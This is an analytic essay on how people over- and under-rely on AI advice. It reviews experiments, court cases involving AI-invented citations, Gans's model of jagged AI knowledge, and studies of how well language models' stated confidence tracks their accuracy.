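In the table, people without AI overestimated their scores by as much as ChatGPT users did, because ChatGPT raised both the scores and the guesses. The table therefore does not support the title of Aalto University's press article, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first experiment offers some evidence for the title's claim, since a statistical model estimated a stronger bias among ChatGPT users than in an earlier sample of people who had worked alone.

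The firmer result is that people's confidence in their answers had low resolution. In the first experiment, it averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so it gave them little help in choosing which answers to check. More than half described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

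GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 on these questions. Models have since improved, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports one that answered every question on an official test correctly. Someone who copied that model's answers and estimated her score at 17 out of 20 would be underestimating it.

### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, introduced the term "jagged frontier." In the experiment, 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group did realistic consulting work, some with GPT-4 and some without.

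In one set of 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants had to invent a new shoe for a neglected market, plan its launch and write the publicity. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher, and the weaker consultants gained the most.

The researchers designed another task to lie outside those abilities. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked sufficient alone, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Consultants who also received brief training in prompting did no better than the other GPT-4 users.

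The consultants did not answer before seeing GPT-4's advice, so the experiment can't measure the two error rates. But if the groups were alike, at least 14 in every 100 consultants, and perhaps 24, got the second task wrong with GPT-4 when they would have got it right without it. The researchers chose one task that suited the model and one that didn't, so the results don't show how often a consultant meets either kind in a normal week.

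Later work found the same mixture of help and harm in other settings. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding an AI tended to improve results where people had been better than the AI, but that the benefit shrank as the AI became the stronger of the two. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI slowed professional software developers by 19%, contrary to expectations. The physicians worked on both sides of the frontier within a single kind of task, and nothing marked the questions that the model would get wrong.

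GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a late-2026 model might well solve the brand problem. But trained professionals, on work similar to their own, did not notice when the model had led them to a wrong answer, and that finding may last longer.

### Invented court citations

Outside the laboratory, courts have documented one kind of over-reliance in detail. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material made up by AI. It held about 712 decisions by late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal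 filings*, 2026).

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin's database includes three decisions from two days in April 2026 about lawyers whose false citations came from specialist legal software. A lawyer might reasonably infer from the purpose of such software that its citations are real.

Using a generated citation without checking it is over-reliance because a free search shows in about a minute whether the case exists. If a lawyer's minute is worth $5 and an invented case would bring a $1,000 fine, an amount that appears several times in the database, checking a citation is worthwhile unless the chance that it is invented is below 1 in 200.

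The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert wrote. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. But part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions from those quarters. He must have been adding older decisions during the year, because the database grew by about 1,620 in that time, while the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390.

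The database also can't show how often lawyers over-rely on AI, because it leaves out the filings nobody caught and the far larger number in which the citations were sound. Charlotin himself does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. A fall in invented cases also does not mean that lawyers are checking more carefully. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions a court had set aside. Checking only that each case exists won't catch either error.

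### Right answers that people reject

No database collects the good advice that people ignored, but the dermatology experiment shows how much under-reliance can reduce accuracy. The 61 times physicians failed to adopt a right answer lowered their accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, while the 17 times they gave up a right answer lowered it by 2.3. The published counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who had simply copied it would have done better than the 82.6% they reached by using their own judgement as well. The Aalto participants also scored slightly below ChatGPT alone in both experiments.

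The physicians did not adopt 33 of 50 right answers that they judged no source supported, compared with only 28 of 121 that they thought at least one source supported. Doubting unsupported answers is a good habit, and it also protected the physicians from nearly all the wrong answers that they judged unsupported.

Whether the physicians were too cautious depends on the stakes. When only the physician or only the model was right, the model was right 78% of the time (171 of 219). If a harmful switch does no more harm than a helpful one does good, a physician who can't tell which switches will help should always switch. If it does four times as much harm, the model would have to be right more than 80% of the time in these cases to justify switching, so she should keep her own answer. The harm and benefit are equal on an exam question, but with a patient, dropping a correct diagnosis of melanoma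 could do much more harm than a correction usually does good.

The physicians also had little chance to learn how good the model was. Each saw 16 of its answers, of which about two were wrong.

Experiments that give everyone advice leave out people who would never ask for it. In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, people did 43% of the harder tasks without AI. AI saved an average of 7.5 seconds overall but added 10 seconds on easier tasks, which implies that it saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. If so, some people used the chatbot on tasks where it slowed them down, while others didn't use it on tasks where it would have helped. The loss is small for a two-minute task, but it could be considerable for someone who never tries AI on work that takes a day.

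### Which error is commoner

The answer depends on whether one counts errors or the chances to make them. The physicians were about equally likely to mishandle right advice and wrong advice, but they rejected right advice more than three times as often, because they received so much more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar reversal with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Its participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they accepted wrong advice in the remaining 15.3%. They therefore rejected 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice, and yet the rejections were still more numerous. (These figures include cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway.)

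More accurate models should shift the balance further towards under-reliance, unless people come to trust them more. Suppose the same physicians made errors at the same rates with a model that was right 98% of the time, and that its mistakes were spread evenly across the questions. In 736 decisions, they would give up a right answer about 4 times and reject right advice about 75 times.

This applies to people who know the subject and have already formed an answer. Over-reliance seems to be more common among people who can't judge the advice and don't find out whether it was right, as in the experiments without feedback. Many of the people who cite invented cases in court filings without a lawyer are probably in that position. They often have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's, so researchers would learn little about them from the two-step design.

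## Uneven and uniform error at the same average accuracy

Suppose a user gains 1 point when a tool gives her a right answer, loses 3 when it gives her a wrong one, and gets 0 for doing the task without it. She breaks even when the tool is right 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%, of the time. If it is right 80% of the time on every task, she gains an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, per task.

A second tool also averages 80%, but it is right on every task in one half and on 60% of tasks in the other. Using it gains her 1 point per task in the strong half and loses her an average of 0.6 points per task in the weak half. The table shows her average points over all her tasks, including those she does herself.

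| Where she uses the tool | Uniform tool | Uneven tool |
|---|---|---|
| On every task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only on the uneven tool's strong half | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Only on the uneven tool's weak half | 0.1 | −0.3 |

If a user accepts every output, the two tools are equally useful. If she accepts only some, the uneven tool can be much more useful than the uniform one or much less, depending on whether she chooses the half where it is more accurate.

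The general rule compares a user who can tell the kinds of task apart with one who can't. Let v be the average value of using the tool on one kind of task. The first user relies on the tool only where v is positive, so on each kind she gets the larger of v and 0. The second has to make one decision for all kinds.

average of max(0, v) ≥ max(0, average of v)

The left side is never smaller than the right, because max(0, v) is never below v or 0. The two sides are equal if v has the same sign on every kind of task, because both users then make the same decisions. Unevenness therefore helps a user only if she can see it and it changes what she should do.

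Uneven error can make a tool worth using even when its average accuracy is too low. If a tool is right 70% of the time on every task, a user who relies on it loses an average of 0.2 points per task. A tool that is right 100% of the time on half the tasks and 40% on the other half has the same average accuracy, but a user who recognises the strong half and relies on the tool only there gains an average of 0.5 points per task.

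Most users can sort their tasks only roughly. If a user sorts a share r of each half correctly, she gains 0.8r − 0.3 points per task from the uneven 80% tool. Accepting everything would gain her 0.2, so sorting is better only if r is above 62.5%. Sorting by coin toss gains 0.1. Below 37.5% she loses points overall, which could happen if she relies on a misleading clue, such as how hard people find the task, and the tool is weak on the tasks people find easy.

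### Gaps between known points

The calculation takes the strong and weak halves as given, whereas *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), derives them from gaps in an AI's knowledge.

In his model, each task is a point on a line, and its right answer is a number. The answer varies randomly along the line, following Brownian motion, so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ. The AI has the right answers for some tasks. For a task between two of these, it uses the value on the straight line connecting their answers, which is the best guess it can make.

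The guess is good close to a known point and worst in the middle of a gap. Its expected squared error is

error = distance to the point on the left × distance to the point on the right / length of the gap

In the middle of a gap of length 2, the error is 1 × 1 / 2, or 0.5. In the middle of a gap of length 8, it is 4 × 4 / 8, or 2. The average error over a whole gap is a sixth of the gap's length. So "error" in this model means how far off an answer is likely to be, not the chance that it is wrong.

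Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But somebody walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If she considers an average of up to 6 metres safe, she would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Similarly, a user whose tasks fall anywhere along the line lands more often in long gaps than in short ones because long gaps take up more of the line.

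The effect is stronger if the known points are placed at random. With an average of λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long, but a task falls, on average, in a gap of length 2/λ. The average error in a gap is a sixth of its length, so the average error a user meets is 1/(3λ).

Gans scores each use of the AI as 1 − error/q, where q is the user's tolerance, the error at which she might as well do without the AI. A perfect answer scores 1, and doing without the AI scores 0. Her tolerance is high if mistakes are easy to fix and low if they are hard to fix. A blind user, who can't see where the gaps are, should adopt the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ), where λ is the average number of known points per unit of length. If λ is 1, the average error is 1/3, so a blind user with a tolerance of 0.25 should not adopt the AI. If she reasoned from the average gap, she would expect an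 error of only 1/6, adopt the AI, and be worse off.

### What a map of the gaps is worth

An informed user sees the likely error on each task and uses the AI only when that error is within her tolerance. She gains something no matter how low her tolerance is, because some tasks lie very close to a known point. The table shows her results, calculated from Gans's formulas for randomly scattered points.

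| Her tolerance, as a multiple of the average error | Value of using the AI on everything | Value of using it only where the error is tolerable | Share of tasks she uses it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

In the first two rows, a blind user does no better than she would without the AI, so the map adds 0.18 and 0.34. In the third row, she already gets 0.50 by accepting everything, and the map adds only 0.05. The map adds the most when the AI is just about good enough to use blindly.

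A slightly better AI doesn't help a blind user whose tolerance is half the average error, because she still shouldn't use it. The informed user benefits from every improvement on tasks she already gives the AI, and she can give it a few more as it improves.

### More knowledge, same proportions

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with more known points. Doubling the pylons on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This halves the average error, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Randomly placed points also leave uneven gaps. The standard deviation of the gaps equals their average however many points there are, so some gaps are always much longer than others. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

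The claim is about proportions, but a user with a fixed tolerance cares about absolute errors. When the number of known points doubles (from the second row of the table to the third), the share of tasks on which the error is too large for her falls from 39% to 12%.

The result also depends on new points falling at random, but a developer can choose where to put them. On the bridge, the average error is 6.8 / 6, or 1.13. Adding a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span lowers it to 0.60 over that 10-metre stretch, while adding one in the middle of the 2-metre span lowers it only to 1.10. The first improvement is 16 times the second. A test with one question from each gap would show the same improvement for both, because in each case two gaps averaging 5 metres become three averaging 3.3. Developers who work towards such a test have no reason to close the worst gaps first.

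Real models can become more even as they improve. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose an index of how unevenly a model performs relative to people. The index is the spread of the model's scores across tasks, with each score measured in standard deviations above or below the human average. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual reasoning, and the index fell to 0.91.

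Morris and colleagues intend the example only as an illustration, and it covers two tasks. The mathematics test has just 15 questions, and the older model already got 13.2 right on average, so there was little room to improve on its stronger task. The fall also doesn't contradict Gans, since absolute differences shrink in his model too.

### Same density or same average

Gans's model seems to show that unevenness itself makes a tool worse. If the known points were evenly spaced, every gap would be 1/λ long and the average error would be 1/(6λ), half of what it is with random spacing. In general it is

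average error = (1 + CV²) / (6λ)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. It is 0 for even spacing and 1 for random spacing.

But this comparison holds the density of knowledge fixed and lets the average error change. The randomly spaced AI is worse for a blind user because its errors are larger on average. For the average errors to be equal, the evenly spaced AI must have half as many known points, and a blind user then benefits equally from both.

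An informed user gains more from an AI with uneven error than from one with uniform error at the same average. Suppose her tolerance equals the average error. With an AI that makes the same error on every task, she gains 0. With evenly spaced points, the error still varies between the ends and the middle of each gap, and she gains 0.19. With random points, she gains 0.34. Gans proves in general that spreading errors out without changing their average never lowers the value of a map and usually raises it. His model therefore agrees with the 80% example. Irregular knowledge does carry a penalty, which a developer should consider when deciding where to add training data, but that penalty doesn't determine which tool to prefer at the same average.

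The inspection paradox also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which may not be true. The subjects people ask about most are often the ones they have written about most, and AI developers train models on that writing. Many users may therefore land in short gaps more often than an even spread would imply. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, allows for this. In the paper, an organisation loses more than a benchmark suggests exactly when it mostly uses the AI for what the AI does worst. If it mostly uses the AI for what it does best, the benchmark understates how well the AI will perform in practice.

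### How fast a user can learn the map

Nobody hands users a map of the gaps, so Gans also asks how fast they could draw one. He assumes that similar tasks tend to have similar reliability. The user tests the AI on one task at a time, always choosing the task she is least sure about, and each test gives her a noisy reading. After t tests, her uncertainty about the task she knows least about is at most

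4 × noise × γ / (t − t₀)

Here noise is the variance of a single reading, t₀ is the number of tests needed to reduce her uncertainty to the level of the noise, and γ is the most that any t tests could reveal about the map. The important quantity is γ, which grows as she tests more. It grows faster if tasks differ in many ways or if reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. The faster it grows, the more slowly the limit on her uncertainty falls.

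For one fairly rough kind of map (a Matérn process with smoothness 1.5), halving the limit takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect and about 20 times as many if they differ in ten. A clerk who uses a chatbot for one standard form might learn its weak spots in a few weeks, but someone who asks it about everything may never learn them.

Gans calls this result a speed limit on mastery, which is misleading. It limits how uncertain a systematic tester can remain, so it guarantees that she learns at least this fast but doesn't rule out faster learning. It is probably optimistic about ordinary users, because few people deliberately try a tool on the tasks where they trust it least, and in medicine or law they often shouldn't.

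Gans shows what happens to users who don't. Suppose a new version improves on tasks unlike any the user gives it. She relies on the AI only where she already trusts it, so she learns nothing about how it performs elsewhere. She gains nothing from the improvement until she happens to try such a task, and she may never do so. An improvement close to the edge of what she uses it for can help her, because a better result there can persuade her to go a little further. Gans assumes here that updates never make anything worse. Retraining did make some things worse in the programs that Bansal and colleagues tested, so a user who relies on her old map can also run into new errors.

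When error is uniform, she has much less to learn, because every answer she checks, on any subject, is evidence about the same accuracy rate. After she checked 100 answers from a tool that is right 80% of the time, her estimate would typically be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate. If a new version improved, she would find out from whatever task she did next.

### Errors that do unequal harm

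So far, two mistakes have done twice as much harm as one, and an error of 4 has done twice as much harm as an error of 2. When large errors do disproportionate harm, two tools with the same average error are no longer equally useful to a blind user. Gans adds a term for this, so that each use is worth 1 − error/q − φ × (error/q)², where φ sets how much worse large errors are.

With φ = 1, a user whose tolerance q is twice the average error gains 0.25 per task if the error is the same on every task. She gains 0.20 if the points are evenly spaced and only 0.05 if they are random, although the average error is identical in all three cases. If her tolerance is 1.8 times the average, she should still accept the AI with uniform error but refuse the one with random points. This loss falls mainly on users who can't see the gaps, because those who can see them avoid the largest errors.

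The same reasoning explains why people with different stakes may want different tools. Suppose one AI has an average error of 1.0 and another 1.2, but the first makes more very large errors, so its average squared error is 4 and the second's is 2. With φ at 1, users with a tolerance above 10 should choose the first, and those with a tolerance below 10 should choose the second. A student drafting notes could therefore be right to choose the first and a hospital the second, even if both agreed that the first had the lower average error.

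A similar issue arises when one piece of work combines several answers that are each either right or wrong. Suppose a job consists of three tasks of the same kind, and the tools from the opening example make errors independently within each kind.

| Chance that the job succeeds | Uniform tool | Uneven tool |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers must be right | 51% | 61% |
| Two right answers are enough | 90% | 82% |

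The uneven tool concentrates its errors in half of the jobs. This helps when one mistake ruins a job, as in a program whose parts all have to work, because further mistakes in the same job do no more damage. It hurts when a job can tolerate one mistake, as in a literature search that can miss one paper in three, because more of the errors fall in jobs that already have one.

### The price of checking

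The comparison also changes when the user can check the tool's answers. Suppose each check deducts 0.4 points and catches every error, so a wrong answer loses nothing more. With the uniform 80% tool, the user should check everything, which gains her 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points per task. With the uneven tool, if she knows which half of the tasks it is strong on, she can check only the weak half and gain 0.6 points per task. If she can't tell the halves apart, she has to check everything and gains 0.4, the same as with the uniform tool.

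In Gans's model, a check instead shows how large the error on a task is likely to be, and the user then decides whether to use the answer. The check is worthwhile only if it costs less than the user would gain from the map. That gain is 0.34 of the value of a perfect answer in the borderline case, but only 0.05 when her tolerance is twice the average error. Gans concludes that human review is most valuable for systems that are almost good enough. This is true if people would otherwise stop using a system that isn't good enough. If their employer makes them use it for everything, review is worth more the worse the system is. When the tolerance is half the average error, review raises the value from −1.00 to 0.18, a gain of 1.18.

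These calculations assume that people check when checking is worth the effort. An uneven tool might also keep people more alert if they notice its failures, as changing reliability did in the flight simulator.

### Preferring a chance of perfection

Users may also care how errors vary for reasons unrelated to what they earn. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies in which 4,820 participants chose between forecasting methods. All else equal, people preferred the method whose performance varied more.

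Their explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose a person penalizes a forecast by the square root of its error. A forecast that is always off by 1 gets a penalty of 1. One that is equally likely to be perfect or off by 2 gets an average penalty of (0 + 1.41) / 2, or 0.71, so the person prefers it even though the average error is the same.

Even an algorithm that follows the best possible strategy is rarely perfect when the outcome is hard to predict, and this can lead people to reject it in favour of a worse forecaster. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which people became more likely to choose their own forecasts over such an algorithm as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. They thought their own forecasts had a better chance of being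 exactly right.

Dietvorst (2025) followed this up with 16 more studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*. In one, 501 people practised predicting the output of a number machine, with a statistical model's predictions alongside. For half of them, the model was always off by 1. For the others, it was perfect half the time and off by 2 the other half. Participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would decide their bonus. Using either model paid 90 cents on average, and both models did much better than the participants, who were off by an average of 1.77 during practice. Yet only 36% of those given the model that was always off by 1 chose to use it, compared with 51% of those given the one that was sometimes perfect.

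People sometimes gave up money for this preference. In another of the studies, the bonus was designed to favour a model that avoided large errors, but 87% chose one that was more often perfect and sometimes missed badly. The preference reversed when a model was perfect on only 2 trials in 10 and off by 4 or 8 on the rest. At the same expected pay, 92% preferred a model that was always off by 1. The square-root penalty predicts this, since the average penalty would be 1.93 for the erratic model and 1 for the consistent one.

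This is compatible with the pasteurisation experiments, in which a small erratic fault lowered trust more than a large constant one. Operators could compensate for the constant fault by changing the pump's setting. The model that was always off by 1 was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so participants could not correct it, and the constant size of its error did not help them.

However, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (2021), a representative survey, found no sign that people who like risk accept more errors from algorithms, or that people become less sensitive to each additional error. This result and Dietvorst's can both be right, because the survey asked how many wrong decisions people would accept, while Dietvorst varied how far off a prediction was.

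The same distinction limits what these experiments can show about uneven reliability, because they varied the size of errors, not where they occurred. When answers are only right or wrong, both 80% tools have the same four-in-five chance of being right on a randomly chosen task, so a preference for perfect answers gives a user no reason to choose either one. That preference matters for estimates, such as a delivery date or a budget, where people may favor an AI that is usually exact and occasionally far off more than they should.

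### When each kind of error is worse

Uniform error is worse than uneven error for a user who can recognise the uneven tool's weak tasks, if her break-even accuracy lies between that tool's accuracy on those tasks and its accuracy on the rest. She can't avoid any of a uniform tool's errors, and in the opening example she loses 0.3 points per task as a result. She is most likely to recognise the weak tasks when failures follow a simple, visible rule, like the ones players learned in Bansal's assembly-line game.

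If the weak tasks look just like the strong ones, she knows the tool's average accuracy on her own work, and the harm from mistakes simply adds up, then uneven and uniform error are equally bad for her. She should accept all of the tool's output or none of it, and she gets the same result with either kind of error. Uneven error is worse when its largest errors do disproportionate harm, or when her work can tolerate scattered mistakes but not clusters of them.

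However, she may not know the average accuracy on her own work. A published accuracy of 80% applies to the tester's mix of tasks. If three-quarters of her tasks fall in the uneven tool's weak half, accepting everything loses her an average of 0.2 points per task, while the uniform tool still gains her 0.2. Uneven error is therefore riskier for somebody who has to rely on a published average, even if she never tries to sort her tasks. The uneven tool could also do better than its published average if most of her tasks are in the strong half.

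A user who is wrong about where the tool is reliable is also worse off with uneven error than with uniform error. If she uses the tool only on the half of tasks where it is weak, she loses 0.3 points per task, whereas the same habit with a uniform tool only halves her gain, to 0.1.

Learning where an uneven tool is reliable takes time, and the model may change before the user benefits. Suppose she needs 50 tasks to find the strong half, and gains nothing on them because she does the work herself to check the tool. After that she earns 0.5 points per task. With a uniform tool whose accuracy she already knew, she would earn 0.2 points per task from the start, so she catches up only after about 83 tasks in total. If the developer replaces the model before then and its weak half moves, she would have done better with uniform error.

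## Confidence signals, warnings and other aids to calibration

Users benefit most from an unevenly reliable tool when they can tell which tasks it does well and which it does badly. Designers have tried many ways to help them, such as showing a confidence score with each answer, warning about known weaknesses, and making users think before they accept an answer. Researchers often count such an aid as a success if people accept fewer wrong answers, but this can also happen because people accept fewer answers overall.

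Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 questions. The AI is right on 70 and the user on the other 30. The user follows the AI 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. The table compares two aids. A general warning reduces this rate to 40%. The other aid reveals some of the AI's errors without casting doubt on its correct answers.

| | Right advice followed (out of 70) | Wrong advice followed (out of 30) | Final answers that are right |
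|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 42 | 18 | 54 |
| General warning | 28 | 12 | 46 |
| Aid that exposes some errors | 42 | 12 | 60 |

Both aids reduce over-reliance by the same amount, but she gets fewer answers right with the warning than without it. The warning prevents 6 wrong acceptances and causes 14 wrong rejections, so it is worth using only if a wrong acceptance does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

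### Stated confidence

A confidence score can vary from answer to answer, even when the questions look alike, so it could give a user's trust much finer resolution. The table shows two hypothetical models that each give 100 answers at each of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Model A: right out of 100 | Model B: right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 80 |
| 75% | 75 | 60 |
| 55% | 55 | 40 |

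Model A is perfectly calibrated, and model B is overconfident by 15 points in every row. A user who needs 70% accuracy to break even and takes the scores at face value accepts every answer in the top two rows. That is right for model A, but model B's answers in the middle row are only 60% accurate, so accepting them leaves her worse off.

Model B's scores are still useful for deciding what to check. The model makes 120 errors in 300 answers. If she has time to check 100 answers, she finds 60 errors by checking those with the lowest confidence, compared with about 40 by picking at random.

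In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how miscalibrated confidence scores affect people's decisions. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

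| AI's average confidence | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

(These rates are not the ones defined earlier for Schemmer's hotel experiment, so they are good for comparing the three groups but not for comparing over-reliance with under-reliance.)

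A 10-point error in either direction removed about 5 points of the 12-point benefit. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. They had little chance to notice, because they practised on ten photographs and never learned the right answers. Even with the answers, ten photographs would have been too few, because an AI with 80% accuracy gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

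### How well models' confidence tracks accuracy

A user can ask a language model how confident it is in an answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for their confidence on several sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

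One of the tests controlled difficulty directly. The models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and stated the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years. They averaged 34% confidence for a margin of one year, when the true chance was about 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92%. Their confidence therefore rose much less than the true chance did. Confidence followed the true chance much more closely in models that reason at length before answering, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

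A later test covers newer models, though not the leading ones of late 2026. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, which scored 0.367.

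ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and resolution. They call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model although it was underconfident on all four types of question. Comparing each score with a constant guess is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer, so its actual confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% throughout would have earned the volunteer 0.208, but the actual score was 0.105. On this comparison the volunteer knew less than Gemini but had a better idea of which answers were right. It was only one person, however.

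Small models can be much worse at judging their own accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. This may be partly because of how a model turns its internal state into a stated number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the pattern of activity that determines the confidence they state. Adjusting that activity to match the internal estimate made stated confidence more accurate. Chat users have to rely on developers to make this adjustment.

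### How people read a confidence score

Even an accurate confidence score helps only if people know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

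Those readings can lead to opposite actions. Suppose a chatbot gives a dose of medicine with 90% confidence. If that means a one in ten chance that the dose is wrong, the user should check it. But a user who thinks it means that nine-tenths of the answer is accurate may assume the error is in some minor detail and not check the dose.

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with one of several confidence or source indicators, and others had none. The indicators had a small effect on trust and on how accurate the answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking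 at sources.

A score for the whole answer also can't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a heat map that coloured each word by its uncertainty.

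None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and the more detailed ones did not make people more careful. The heat map increased agreement with the model. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, and people shown the diagram also searched the web or opened the links provided less often.

The heat map may mislead because a word's probability can differ from the probability that the statement is true. A model can give "begins" a low probability in a true sentence because "starts" would fit equally well, yet give a false date a high probability. The three displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

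*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Users need some knowledge of their own to make that distinction.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A user can also measure a model's consistency by asking the same question in several new conversations, where the model can't see its earlier answers, and comparing the results. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, distinguish consistency, which takes at least two answers to measure, from confidence, which concerns one answer.

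Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and the user takes the majority of three runs. If the runs are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But if the model makes the same mistakes on every run, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The middle column of the table shows a mixed case, in which the model always gets one question in ten wrong and makes its other mistakes at random.

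| | Independent errors | Half the errors repeat | All errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| All three runs agree | 52% of questions | 73% of questions | 100% of questions |
| Right when all three agree | 98.5% | 86.2% | 80% |
| Majority is right when one run differs | 80% | 88.9% | (never happens) |

When errors are independent, agreement is excellent evidence that an answer is correct, and the user can concentrate her checking on the split votes. This advice fails in the mixed case, where the model always gets some questions wrong, because unanimous answers are slightly less reliable than split ones. A split vote shows that the question isn't one of those the model always gets wrong.

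Agreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence against random error when the question is open, since two random wrong guesses at a date, for example, will seldom match. Agreement does not rule out a mistake the model makes every time. Asking a different model may expose such a mistake, unless both models learned it from the same text.

Seeing inconsistencies seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

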